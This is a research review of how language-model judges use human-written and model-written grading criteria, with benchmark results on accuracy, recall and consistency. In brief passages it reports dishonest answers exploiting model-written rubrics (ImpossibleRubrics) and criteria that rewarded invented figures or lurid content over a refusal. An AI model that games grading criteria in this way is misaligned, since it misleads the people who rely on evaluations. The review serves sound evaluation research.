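Judges score 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with their own. With human criteria, six of the seven score within three points of one another, and GPT-4o-mini scores well below them. DeepSeek-v3.2 ranks last without criteria but second with human ones.

The judges' own criteria add 19 points for DeepSeek but no more than 6.5 for any other model. Part of these gains may come from the judge checking one item at a time instead of making an overall comparison. The comparison between the judges' own criteria and human criteria avoids this problem, because only the list changes.

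A stronger judge wouldn't make up for bad criteria. On 100 of the pairs, two people picked the better response 92% of the time with the human criteria but only 61% with criteria that Gemini had written. Gemini scored 83% with the human criteria and 54% with its own. The people never judged without criteria, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done on their own.

More computation didn't help either. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 sets of criteria instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Two rounds of revision changed either model's accuracy by a point or less. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human-written criteria drawn at random from the list, and 85.3% with up to eight.

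### What the models' lists leave out

Zhang and colleagues used two measures to find out what was wrong with the models' lists. Recall is the share of human criteria that match at least one generated criterion, and the unmatched rate is the share of generated criteria that match no human criterion. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses, so "is the explanation good?" doesn't match "does it mention compound interest?" A language model decided whether criteria matched, and people who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 79% of them.

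| Method | Criteria per request | Recall | Unmatched rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

For a request with five human criteria, OpenRubrics would typically recover two or three of them and add about eleven others. CheckEval may have the best recall because it starts from general criteria that people chose.

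The models' lists did worst on the safety pairs. Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3% of these right with its own criteria and 91.3% with human ones. The 25.3% is far below chance, so its own list was misleading. In one case, a user asked for a lurid description of a real singer's headless body. The human list required a refusal, while the model's list required vivid detail, so the response that supplied it scored well.

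The prompt for writing the lists is probably partly to blame. Its instructions were to check whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives", and a refusal fails that test by definition. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different prompt to have Gemini 3 Flash think about likely failures before writing its criteria. Its accuracy on the safety pairs was 50.0%, which is twice as high but no better than guessing.

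### The savings question

One user in RubricBench wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The question can't be answered without knowing the interest rate and whether the user would deposit 120,000 once or every year. At 3% interest, compounded yearly, a single deposit would grow to about 291,000. At 5%, it would grow to about 519,000. Yearly deposits at 3% would grow to about 5.7 million.

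One response asks for the interest rate and calculates nothing, while the other assumes 3% and gives a figure. The human-written list has three criteria: the response should point out that the rate and compounding frequency are missing, not calculate a figure from guessed values, and ask for the missing information. By these criteria, the response that asks for the rate wins easily.

The model's list instead checks whether the arithmetic is right, given whatever the response assumed. The response that invented a 3% rate passes, while the one that asked for the rate fails because it gives no number. The mistake is in the list, so a judge that followed it would have to approve the first response even if it recognised the 3% as a guess.

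The human-written list is also debatable. A response that gave totals at 1%, 3% and 5% and then asked which rate applied would break the rule against guessed values, but it might be more useful than only asking for the rate.

The same fault appeared when a user asked for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB's format and handles "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human-written list required the response to admit this and state which queries it supports. The model's list treated "all the cases" as a requirement, required a library the user hadn't mentioned, and favoured code falsely presented as complete.

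### Errors that remain with human criteria

Even with human criteria, the seven judges got about 15 to 27% of the pairs wrong. Often they noted that a response had failed a criterion, but their verdicts didn't reflect the failure. In one case, a user needed a complete replacement for a function that places planets in a game. The judge noted that one response contained only a partial patch, but chose it because it explained the problem better.

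In another case, the user wanted a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. Neither response was both a screenplay and about a real quarterback. The judge counted the criteria each response met and chose a screenplay about a fictional player, which met four out of five. Counting treats the essential requirement as one item among several, as the weighted sum did with the dangerous bicarbonate dose. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as binding, which would help here if a program enforced them.

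Sometimes the list can't decide the case. Two answers about drinking water met every criterion, so the judge invented another reason to prefer one.

In the 100-pair test with the human lists, people were wrong on 8% of the pairs and Gemini on 17%. About half of Gemini's errors may therefore come from applying the criteria badly, and the rest from incomplete lists or doubtful labels.

### How far to trust the gap

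RubricBench overstates how badly judges do without criteria, because many of its pairs were chosen because length, formatting or confidence favors the wrong response. Judges have much less to gain from criteria on more ordinary pairs. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Its average score fell from 87.0% without criteria to 78.5% with criteria it wrote itself.

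The small benefit of a judge's own criteria also mostly disappeared when Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on RubricBench. Their five judges averaged 57.4% without criteria and 57.3% with their own. GPT-5.4, tested separately, scored 61.1% without criteria and 60.3% with its own. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without criteria, but 40.2% in the original study with an almost identical prompt. Differences of a few points in the table above therefore mean little. The advantage of human criteria is more robust, since GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with them in the repeat.

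The matching figures are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because a sensible criterion counts as an error if the annotators didn't write it. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model rate how necessary each criterion was. It gave the lowest rating, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9% of the models' criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. If that is roughly right, most of the unmatched criteria are reasonable but don't distinguish between the two responses.

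How well model-written criteria agree with human ones also depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written lists with physicians' lists from HealthBench. A score that combines recall with the share of generated criteria that match was about 0.5 under a lenient definition and as low as 0.1 under a strict one. Human lists can also contain criteria that no reader would guess from the request. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a study of criteria for financial research, notes that the expert lists in one benchmark include many facts the user didn't ask for.

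### Showing the writer some responses

A model that sees only the request tends to write criteria that nearly every response meets. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, try to fix this by giving it sample responses to tell apart. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), works as follows:

1. *Draft.* The model reads the request and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first list.
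2. *Split.* If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones.
3. *Filter.* The method drops criteria that overlap with others, and criteria that favour a response from the small model Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o.
4. *Repeat.* It keeps splitting and filtering until it has rejected about 15 proposals.
5. *Weight.* Criteria that tend to agree count for less. For example, if two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with the rest, each gets a weight of 1/√1.8, or about 0.75, so together they count as 1.5 votes instead of 2.

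The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, and on PPE, which consists of human votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Criteria | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o scored about 12 points lower on both benchmarks when given criteria written from the request alone. Ties may explain some of the drop, since two similar responses can easily meet the same number of broad criteria.

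The gain on JudgeBench may have come from Gemini's solutions rather than from better criteria. The solutions may have shown GPT-4o the right answer, much as a reference answer did for the mathematics questions in MT-Bench. Most JudgeBench questions, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, have right answers, and GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair. RRD scored 62.3% when Shen and colleagues took the samples from GPT-4o alone, and 72.4% when they took them from Gemini alone. The 6.6-point gain on PPE is harder to explain this way, because PPE measures people's preferences.

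RRD didn't close the gap on RubricBench. Shen and colleagues hadn't released their code, so Sun and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, RRD scored 57.6%, below the 59.0% the same model scored with its own simple checklist. Building RRD's lists took 273,232 checks of sample responses, or about 238 per pair.

### Borrowing criteria from similar requests

For a new medical question, Dhole and Agichtein's *RubricRAG* finds the 20 most similar HealthBench questions and puts them in the model's prompt, along with the criteria that physicians wrote for them. The model then writes criteria for the new question.

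Qwen3-14B, a small open model, generated the criteria. To test them, Dhole and Agichtein had a judge score one physician-written response to each of 300 questions, once with the generated criteria and once with the physicians' own. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when the model was shown no examples, 0.47 with randomly chosen examples and 0.55 with similar ones. Showing the model similar examples worked better than fine-tuning it on physicians' lists, which gave a correlation of 0.46. The share of physicians' criteria missing from the generated lists fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of generated criteria that matched none of the physicians' fell from 56% to 42%.

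One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. Without examples, the model wrote general criteria, such as recommending an immediate transfer and listing danger signs. With similar questions as examples, it added practical criteria about preparing for transport and caring for the mother during the wait. Neither set of criteria included the physicians' advice to raise the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, which is a specific fact like the bicarbonate dose.

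The longer list also had overlapping criteria. It gave 10 points for advising a transfer to a better-equipped hospital and took away 10 for failing to stress one, so a single omission could lower the score by 20 points. The physicians' list has a similar overlap.

Like Health-SCORE, RubricRAG still depends on people to write the original criteria, and for enough questions that a new one will have close relatives.

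### Support Vector Rubrics

Sun and colleagues came much closer to the human result on RubricBench with a shared bank of 1,024 criteria. They argue that models fail because the criteria they write describe good responses in general, when the judge needs criteria that separate two close ones.

The method learns its bank of criteria from about 36,600 labelled pairs in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B proposes criteria that the preferred response meets better than the other. A small network learns which criteria suit a request from the words in it, and the system also learns a general weight for each criterion. The system then finds the pairs it gets wrong or barely gets right, has a model write plausible but inferior responses to make them harder, and derives new criteria from the results. The method is named after support vector machines, classifiers that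 also depend on the examples closest to the decision boundary.

For a new request, the system picks six criteria before it sees the responses. The judge compares the responses on each one, and a program computes a margin:

margin = a₁w₁z₁ + a₂w₂z₂ + … + a₆w₆z₆

Here a is a criterion's relevance to the request, w is its general weight, and z measures how far the first response beats the second on it. z starts at 1 if only the first response meets the criterion, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The judge then adds 0.25 if it rates the first response higher on that criterion, or subtracts 0.25 if it rates the second higher. Suppose the products aw are 0.6 and 0.2 for two criteria and zero for the rest. If only the first response meets the more important criterion and the second is slightly better on the other, the margin is 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.70, so the first response wins.

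| Criteria, with GPT-OSS-120B as judge | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Its own | 59.0% |
| Six from the bank, equal weights | 64.3% |
| One from the bank | 81.5% |
| Six from the bank, learned weights | 82.8% |
| Human | 83.1% |

The bank nearly matches the human criteria, and it also works with other judges, averaging 80.6% across five of them. The bank and the human lists led to different results on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. Both were wrong on only 42 pairs, compared with about 33 expected if their errors were unrelated. The system has evidently reached a similar score without learning to write the criteria that the annotators wrote.

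The bank also does little to tailor the criteria to each case. Coding requests make up nearly a quarter of the benchmark, but criteria about code account for only 32 of some 45,700 selections in the researchers' count. Safety criteria account for almost a third, although only 7% of the pairs concern safety. Together with the 81.5% from a single criterion, these figures make the bank look more like a general standard with well-tuned weights than a set of criteria for each case. Cao and colleagues had also improved their judges by learning weights for a fixed list.

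RubricBench took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the test, but the system could still have learned the preferences of HelpSteer3's labellers. On the three general benchmarks, the system averaged 87.2%, practically the same as the judge without criteria.

The bank still makes errors where it lacks a criterion. It has none for whether the response did the task at all, so it ranked tips on improving a personal statement above the rewritten statement the user wanted. It also has none for asking for missing information, so when a user pasted in 29 unexplained numbers, it ranked a confident calculation above a question about what they meant. It would probably get the savings question wrong for the same reason.

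### Newer models

Results from later in 2026 show some progress, though not on RubricBench. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft five lists of criteria per request and keep the one that best separated a strong model's responses from a weak one's. The model then looked for gaps, partly by writing a response that met every criterion and having a reviewer find what was still missing. On four benchmarks with expert criteria, the average rank correlation with the experts' scores rose from 0.36 for a first draft to 0.43 after two rounds, compared with 0.39 for RRD.

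On RubricBench, Rubricon's lists picked the better response only 59.8% of the time, even though Tkachenko and colleagues counted only pairs with a clear difference in score. An agent free to build its lists in any way scored 59.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review and improve the generated lists.

Newer models may be less prone to the mistake in the savings example. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the criteria for unanswerable requests, a dishonest answer could exploit them for 26% of the requests. The rate was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8% for Claude Opus 5, though the rates depended heavily on which model checked the answers.

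Skalnes and colleagues tested whether an answer that satisfies a model's criteria also satisfies an expert's. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions, then edited each answer as little as possible to meet every criterion on a model-written list. When Opus 5 wrote the list, the edited answers met a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had missed. Lists from two other recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, produced no significant improvement.

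Edits in the other direction had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answers to fail every criterion on the model's list, the edited answers also failed 55 to 70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met. This is an easier test, since an answer that fails every criterion on one sensible list will probably do badly on another. Still, the results suggest that a developer can use model-written criteria to notice when answers have become much worse, but can't rely on them to find what a decent answer still lacks.

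## When written criteria fail to improve the verdict

Expert criteria don't always help judges, although human-written criteria gave them a large advantage on RubricBench. In a study of legal work, lawyers and language models both ranked answers better by comparing them with each other than by scoring them against rubrics that legal experts had written for each task.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

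*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task is to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour. Each task has a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria. Some criteria add points, and others deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

To get answers whose quality they knew in advance, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write them under a prompt that set six qualities, including precision and nuance, to the same level: "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". A grading method works if it ranks the answers in that order.

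Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience alternated between two methods from task to task. In one, they used the rubric to score three answers separately, one from each level. In the other, they saw the three answers in pairs and picked the better one in each pair without the rubric. The median time was 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per rubric score.

For each task, Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments into a ranking of the three levels. They measured how well it matched the intended order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 for the reverse order. Random rankings average 0. The rankings from comparisons averaged 0.908, and those from rubric scores averaged 0.150.

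Individual lawyers were less reliable than these figures suggest. A single comparison favoured the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time, and a single pair of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. Pooling many judgements turns a modest edge into a nearly perfect ranking. If 17 lawyers, the average number per comparison, vote independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

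Language models showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4's rankings had an average correlation of 0.421 with the intended order when it compared answers and −0.250 when it used the rubrics. All eight models in the study did better when comparing answers. The table shows how often individual judgments by the lawyers and five of the models favoured the answer from the higher level.

| Grader | Comparing pairs | Scoring with the rubric |
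|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

### Penalties, ties and length

GPT-5.4 judged poorly with rubrics largely because of the deductions. On average it awarded 9.4 points to intermediate answers, 9.9 to good ones and 10.3 to excellent ones, which is the right order. But it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, which cancelled out the differences and left totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, which probably gave GPT-5.4 more chances to find faults. When Yang and colleagues removed the deductions, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 scored the excellent level above the intermediate one rose from 37% to 83%.

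Removing the deductions raised the lawyers' share only from 57% to 63%. The main problem was that the lawyers' criteria rarely separated the answers. Two answers from different levels earned the same points on about three quarters of the criteria. Shen and colleagues designed their method to fix the same weakness in model-written criteria. In five of the legal rubrics, most criteria concerned completeness, and Claude may have covered most of the required points even when the prompt asked for intermediate work.

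Length may also have made the comparisons look better than they should. The answer from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have been right almost every time. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues brought lawyers back to rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs, this time with a new version of the weaker answer that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

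If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, one can split the original lead over chance into two parts:

- effect of length = (70.3 − 43.7)/2 = 13.3 points
- effect of everything else = (70.3 + 43.7)/2 − 50 = 7.0 points

Length then accounts for about 66% of the lead. With length balanced, the lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57% of the time, close to the 54.2% they reached with rubrics. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, so they are only roughly comparable. A longer legal answer may also be better because it can cover more exceptions. Still, the follow-up makes the advantage of comparing answers look much smaller than the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 suggests.

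### Two changes at once

The study can't show that the rubrics did harm, because the graders who had them scored answers one at a time, while the graders without them compared answers. When language models compared answers, their only criterion was which one "better satisfies the task". Comparing may be easier than scoring, the rubrics may have been a poor guide, or both may be true.

An experiment that separated these explanations would need four arrangements, two of which are missing.

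| | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | Missing | Tested |
| Two answers side by side | Tested | Missing |

If the rubrics are at fault, graders should do better without them, whether they score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. If scoring answers one at a time is at fault, graders should do better when comparing pairs, with or without a rubric. The answers in each pair should be about equally long. A language model could judge the same answers in all four arrangements, but lawyers would remember them, so each lawyer should see a given answer only once.

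*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, covers one of the missing arrangements, a judge that uses the rubric to compare answers with each other. On US exams, this judge matched one that scored each answer against the rubric, which suggests that comparing isn't a large advantage in itself. But exam questions tend to have more definite answers than a client's request for advice, so the result may not apply to Harvey's tasks.

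### Checklists in an unchanged format

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, a 2025 study by Momoka Furuhashi and colleagues, kept the format fixed and changed only the criteria. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways. One used a basic prompt and another used the TICK prompt. The other four had GPT-4o consider possible answers, write half as many questions, write 50% more questions, or revise its first list.

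Eight judges, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, used these checklists to compare pairs of answers from LLMBar, which includes many answers designed to mislead a judge. They also used the checklists to score single answers from InFoBench, a test of instruction following.

The researchers also tried using checklists only for doubtful cases. Each judge first decided a case ten times without a checklist. For pairs, the number of minority votes measured the judge's uncertainty, so a 7 to 3 split scored three. The judge used a checklist only if that number reached a threshold. Selective learning, the method of Jwa and colleagues, also does its extra work only on cases where the judge is uncertain.

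On pairs, selective use of checklists brought significant gains in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. The gains depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B improved with all six methods, Qwen2.5 7B with five and Qwen2.5 32B with three, while the other four judges didn't improve significantly with any. On single answers, none of the 48 combinations showed a significant gain.

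These results count against using a checklist for every case, but not against checklists in general. Six of the eight judges were least accurate on pairs when they had no checklist. For single answers, an improvement is difficult to detect because the human scores were unreliable. The correlation between the experts' scores was only 0.353 on the easier half of InFoBench and 0.519 on the harder half.

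Furuhashi and colleagues then removed questions one at a time to find which ones moved the scores of Qwen2.5 7B away from the human scores. In checklists that had made the judge worse, roughly 40% of the questions did this, most of them only very slightly. When the researchers read the most harmful questions, they considered more than 85% of them reasonable, and many of these matched criteria that people had written for the same requests. A sensible criterion can evidently lower agreement with human scores, perhaps because the judge misapplies it or because the people who gave the scores did not care much about it.

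### How much detail adds

An older experiment gives one reason why detailed criteria may add little. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) took answers from eight datasets that included human ratings for qualities such as coherence, and had judges score each answer on its own. A generic prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5, a second added the criterion's name, and a full rubric also defined the criterion and described each score. The table shows the average correlation with the human ratings.

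| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

GPT-4 Turbo improved when the prompt named the criterion, but adding the definition made almost no difference. The gain from the name is partly trivial, because the generic prompt didn't specify which quality people had rated. The two largest Llama and GPT models improved least with a full rubric, while Llama 3 8B and Mistral improved more. Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with the name alone.

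These models are now old, and the experiment has limited bearing on case-specific criteria, which can supply facts the judge lacks, such as the bicarbonate dose. But more detail can also do harm when criteria are case-specific. *SoK* reports a legal grading study in which agreement fell after language models elaborated on human-written rubrics.

### Whether judges obey their criteria

Criteria can't improve a verdict if the judge doesn't apply them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Bagaria and colleagues, tests this with answers to HealthBench questions. The researchers had Mistral 7B rewrite criteria to mean the opposite. The study's only judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, then graded the same answer against both versions. Its verdict reversed as expected for only 16.8% of the answers that Gemma wrote and 32.2% of those that Llama wrote.

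These figures also make the judge look worse than it was. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to recommend a blood test, and the reversed version requires it to advise against one. An answer that never mentions blood tests fails both, so the judge is right not to change its verdict. Qwen failed the answer under both versions in 82.4% of Gemma's cases and 64.7% of Llama's. Passing the answer under both versions is much harder to defend, but Qwen did so in only 0.8% of Gemma's cases and 3.1% of Llama's.

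Bagaria and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they kept the criterion and reversed the answer. Mistral 7B wrote one answer to meet each criterion and another to violate it. Over 493 such pairs, Qwen's verdicts were:

- right on both answers: 37.7%
- wrong on both: 17.8%
- a pass for both: 21.7%
- a fail for both: 22.7%

Qwen passed 59.4% of the answers that should have passed and failed 60.4% of those that should have failed. A coin toss would get 50% of each right. A small model wrote the answers, and although the researchers checked them by hand, some may not have met or broken the criterion as intended. The result is a good reason not to trust a small judge with a medical rubric. It is weaker evidence about stronger judges such as GPT-4.1, which did about as well as physicians on HealthBench's consensus criteria.

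In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.4, by reversing the numbers on the scale and keeping the criteria the same, so "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that follows the new scale should give a 2 where it previously gave a 4, so subtracting the new score from 6 should recover the old one.

Since judges also change their scores between identical runs, Kim and colleagues ran the original scale twice and calculated a deficit:

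deficit = agreement between two runs of the original scale − agreement between the original and reversed scales

When scoring summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time but matched them only 80.8% of the time on the reversed scale, a deficit of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 had a similar match rate on the reversed scale, 81.9%, but it repeated its own scores only 86.2% of the time, so its deficit was about 4 points.

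The deficit exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. For GPT-5.4 it was about 4 points or less on four of the five benchmarks, but 15.5 points on MT-Bench, which used a ten-point scale. The test shows that a judge's score depends partly on the usual meaning of a number, even when the rubric gives it a different one. It doesn't show that judges ignore criteria, because people would probably also make mistakes on a scale where 1 is best.

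The problem was often smaller for criteria that a judge could check against a text. On the summaries, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency (whether the source supports the summary's claims) and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues offer this link only as a hypothesis, because safety was among the worst affected qualities on another benchmark even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

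A simple remedy is to score each answer on both scales and average the results. Compared with one run on the original scale, this raised accuracy in 17 of 21 tests on pairs, by up to 3.3 points. However, it takes twice as many runs, and some of the gain may come from having a second score to break ties.

Judges can also break the rule for combining criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) used pairs of responses with known results on five yes-or-no criteria. The judge could choose a response only if it did at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. If the criteria conflicted, as when one response met three and the other met the remaining two, the judge had to decline to choose. In all 577 cases where judges chose a response without support from the rule and kept that choice after a swap, they chose the one favoured by more criteria. They were counting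 criteria instead of applying the rule, though this figure doesn't measure how often they broke it. HealthBench avoids this mistake by using a program to combine the judge's answers.

### Edits that raise agreement

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested which edits to a rubric bring a judge's scores closer to human ones. They used existing human scores for three sets of school essays and for InFoBench, and edited only the instructions given to the judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

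Each judge assessed the criteria in three ways: all in one call, each in a separate call, and each in a separate call with more context and three scored examples (one strong, one middling and one weak). The table shows Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and the human scores.

| Task | Judge | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls, context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice in one set of essays | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
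| Word choice in one set of essays | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| InFoBench criteria | GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| InFoBench criteria | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Asking each question in a separate call helped most on InFoBench, where judges answered "yes" too often when given all the questions at once. The effect was smaller and less consistent on the essays, where GPT-4o did significantly better with a single call on four of the 13 criteria.

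Context and examples raised GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 but significantly lowered Llama's on three. On InFoBench they made little difference, probably because the examples came from other requests with different criteria. Huynh and colleagues added context and examples together, so their essay results don't show which had the larger effect.

Other work gives mixed support to scoring each criterion in a separate call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria in the same call, even for the same response. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested newer judges with separate and combined calls, and found a clear difference in accuracy in only four combinations of judge and dataset. Separate calls also cost more, so a developer should check on a sample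 whether they help.

The order in which a rubric lists its scores can also affect the verdict. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges tend to prefer scores at particular positions in the list. Using a few random orders reduced the resulting error for most models, but agreement with people improved mainly for the models with the strongest bias.

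More complex rubrics tended to lower agreement with human scores in Huynh and colleagues' results. GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.437 with the human scores on the essay set with the most complex rubric, compared with 0.695 and 0.629 on the other two sets. The essays differed too, so complexity may not be the only cause. A strict rule for combining criteria also tended to lower agreement. Under this rule, one essay beat another only if it was at least equal on every criterion, so disagreement on a single criterion could undo the result.

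Splitting an overall judgment into criteria did not reliably help either. On InFoBench, GPT-4o's agreement with human ratings (tau) was 0.536 for overall scores and 0.464 for separate criteria. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because people rated overall quality on a five-point scale but answered yes or no to each criterion. Judges agreed more with people's overall scores on InFoBench when the three human annotators agreed with one another. Low agreement can therefore be a sign that people don't share a standard, which a longer rubric for the judge won't fix.

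### When criteria are worth adding

Criteria are most likely to help when they tell the judge something it doesn't know or tends to overlook, such as a safe dose or a length limit. The judge must also be able to check them, preferably against the response or a source text. Criteria used to rank responses need to distinguish between them. A developer can test this by applying the rubric to a sample and looking for criteria that nearly every response meets. Some of these are still worth keeping, because a rule against a dangerous dose may matter in only one case in a thousand. The scoring formula needs a separate test, since GPT-5.4's penalties reversed a ranking that the other criteria had got right.

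The developer should then run the judge with and without the criteria on the same labelled pairs, in the same format. Only the pairs on which the verdict changes show whether the criteria help. Suppose the criteria change 30 of 200 verdicts, correcting 20 and making 10 wrong. Accuracy rises by five points, but a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten if the criteria made no real difference. Confirming a gain of that size would take several hundred pairs.

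A rubric that ranks answers poorly may still help explain a verdict. A lawyer told only that a draft lost a comparison doesn't know which clause to fix. Yang and colleagues suggest giving graders the rubric as a guide while they compare answers, which is one of the two arrangements their study left out.

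## Which approach gives more consistent verdicts

Criteria that don't make a judge more accurate might still make it more consistent. However, people use the word "consistency" for five different things, and even a fixed prompt guarantees none of them:

- *Between reruns*: the judge gives the same verdict when nothing has changed.
- *Between orders*: it picks the same response after the two are swapped.
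- *Between wordings*: it gives the same verdict when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning.
- *Between formats*: the response it prefers in a pairwise comparison also gets the higher pointwise score.
- *Between judges*: different models give the same verdict.

### Reruns, order and format

When Yorke reran GPT-4.1 with the same prompt, about a fifth of the outcomes changed. Some other judges vary more. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) repeated the same prompts with 25 judges on four tasks, nearly always at temperature zero. The verdicts matched between 63% and 100% of the time, depending on the judge and the task.

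A judge's consistency also depends on the software around the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 99.8% of its ratings of summaries when the researchers called it directly, but only 68.4% when they sent the same items in batches of fifty through an agent harness, a program that runs a model as an agent. A developer who measures a judge's consistency in one setting can't assume it holds in another.

Swapping the order of the responses also changes many verdicts under a fixed prompt. Jwa and colleagues' case-specific prompts without learning did no better than a fixed prompt on one benchmark and did worse on the other.

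*FairJudge* gives an example of a judge contradicting itself between scoring answers and comparing them. A user wanted a sentence about manufacturers shortened without losing any meaning, and both answers left out "all around the globe". DeepSeek-V3 gave one answer an 8, calling the omission slight, and the other a 6, calling the same omission important. When it compared them directly, it declared a tie.

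### Rewording the prompt

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording the prompt changes a judge's verdicts. For example, "Is the response understandable?" became a question about whether the response is clear and easy to comprehend. They used 33 combinations of dataset and judging task. For each task, they used the original prompt and four rewordings by Claude 3 Opus, and people checked the rewordings for changes of meaning. Five models judged with all five wordings, giving 825 conditions (33 × 5 × 5).

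The models' repeated verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 when the prompt stayed identical. Ten people who followed the reworded instructions reached 0.80. The human figure is uncertain because Subasic and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was only 0.63.

For models with reworded prompts, the paper gives two figures, 0.24 in the text and an average of 0.40 in a table. The two probably measure different things. The table compares the five wordings within each model and averages the results over the models. The 0.24 fits the paper's separate results for yes-or-no tasks (0.21) and rating tasks (0.28), which seem to pool all 25 combinations of model and wording. If so, it also includes disagreement between models, and the effect of rewording alone is a fall from 0.89 to 0.40, which is still large.

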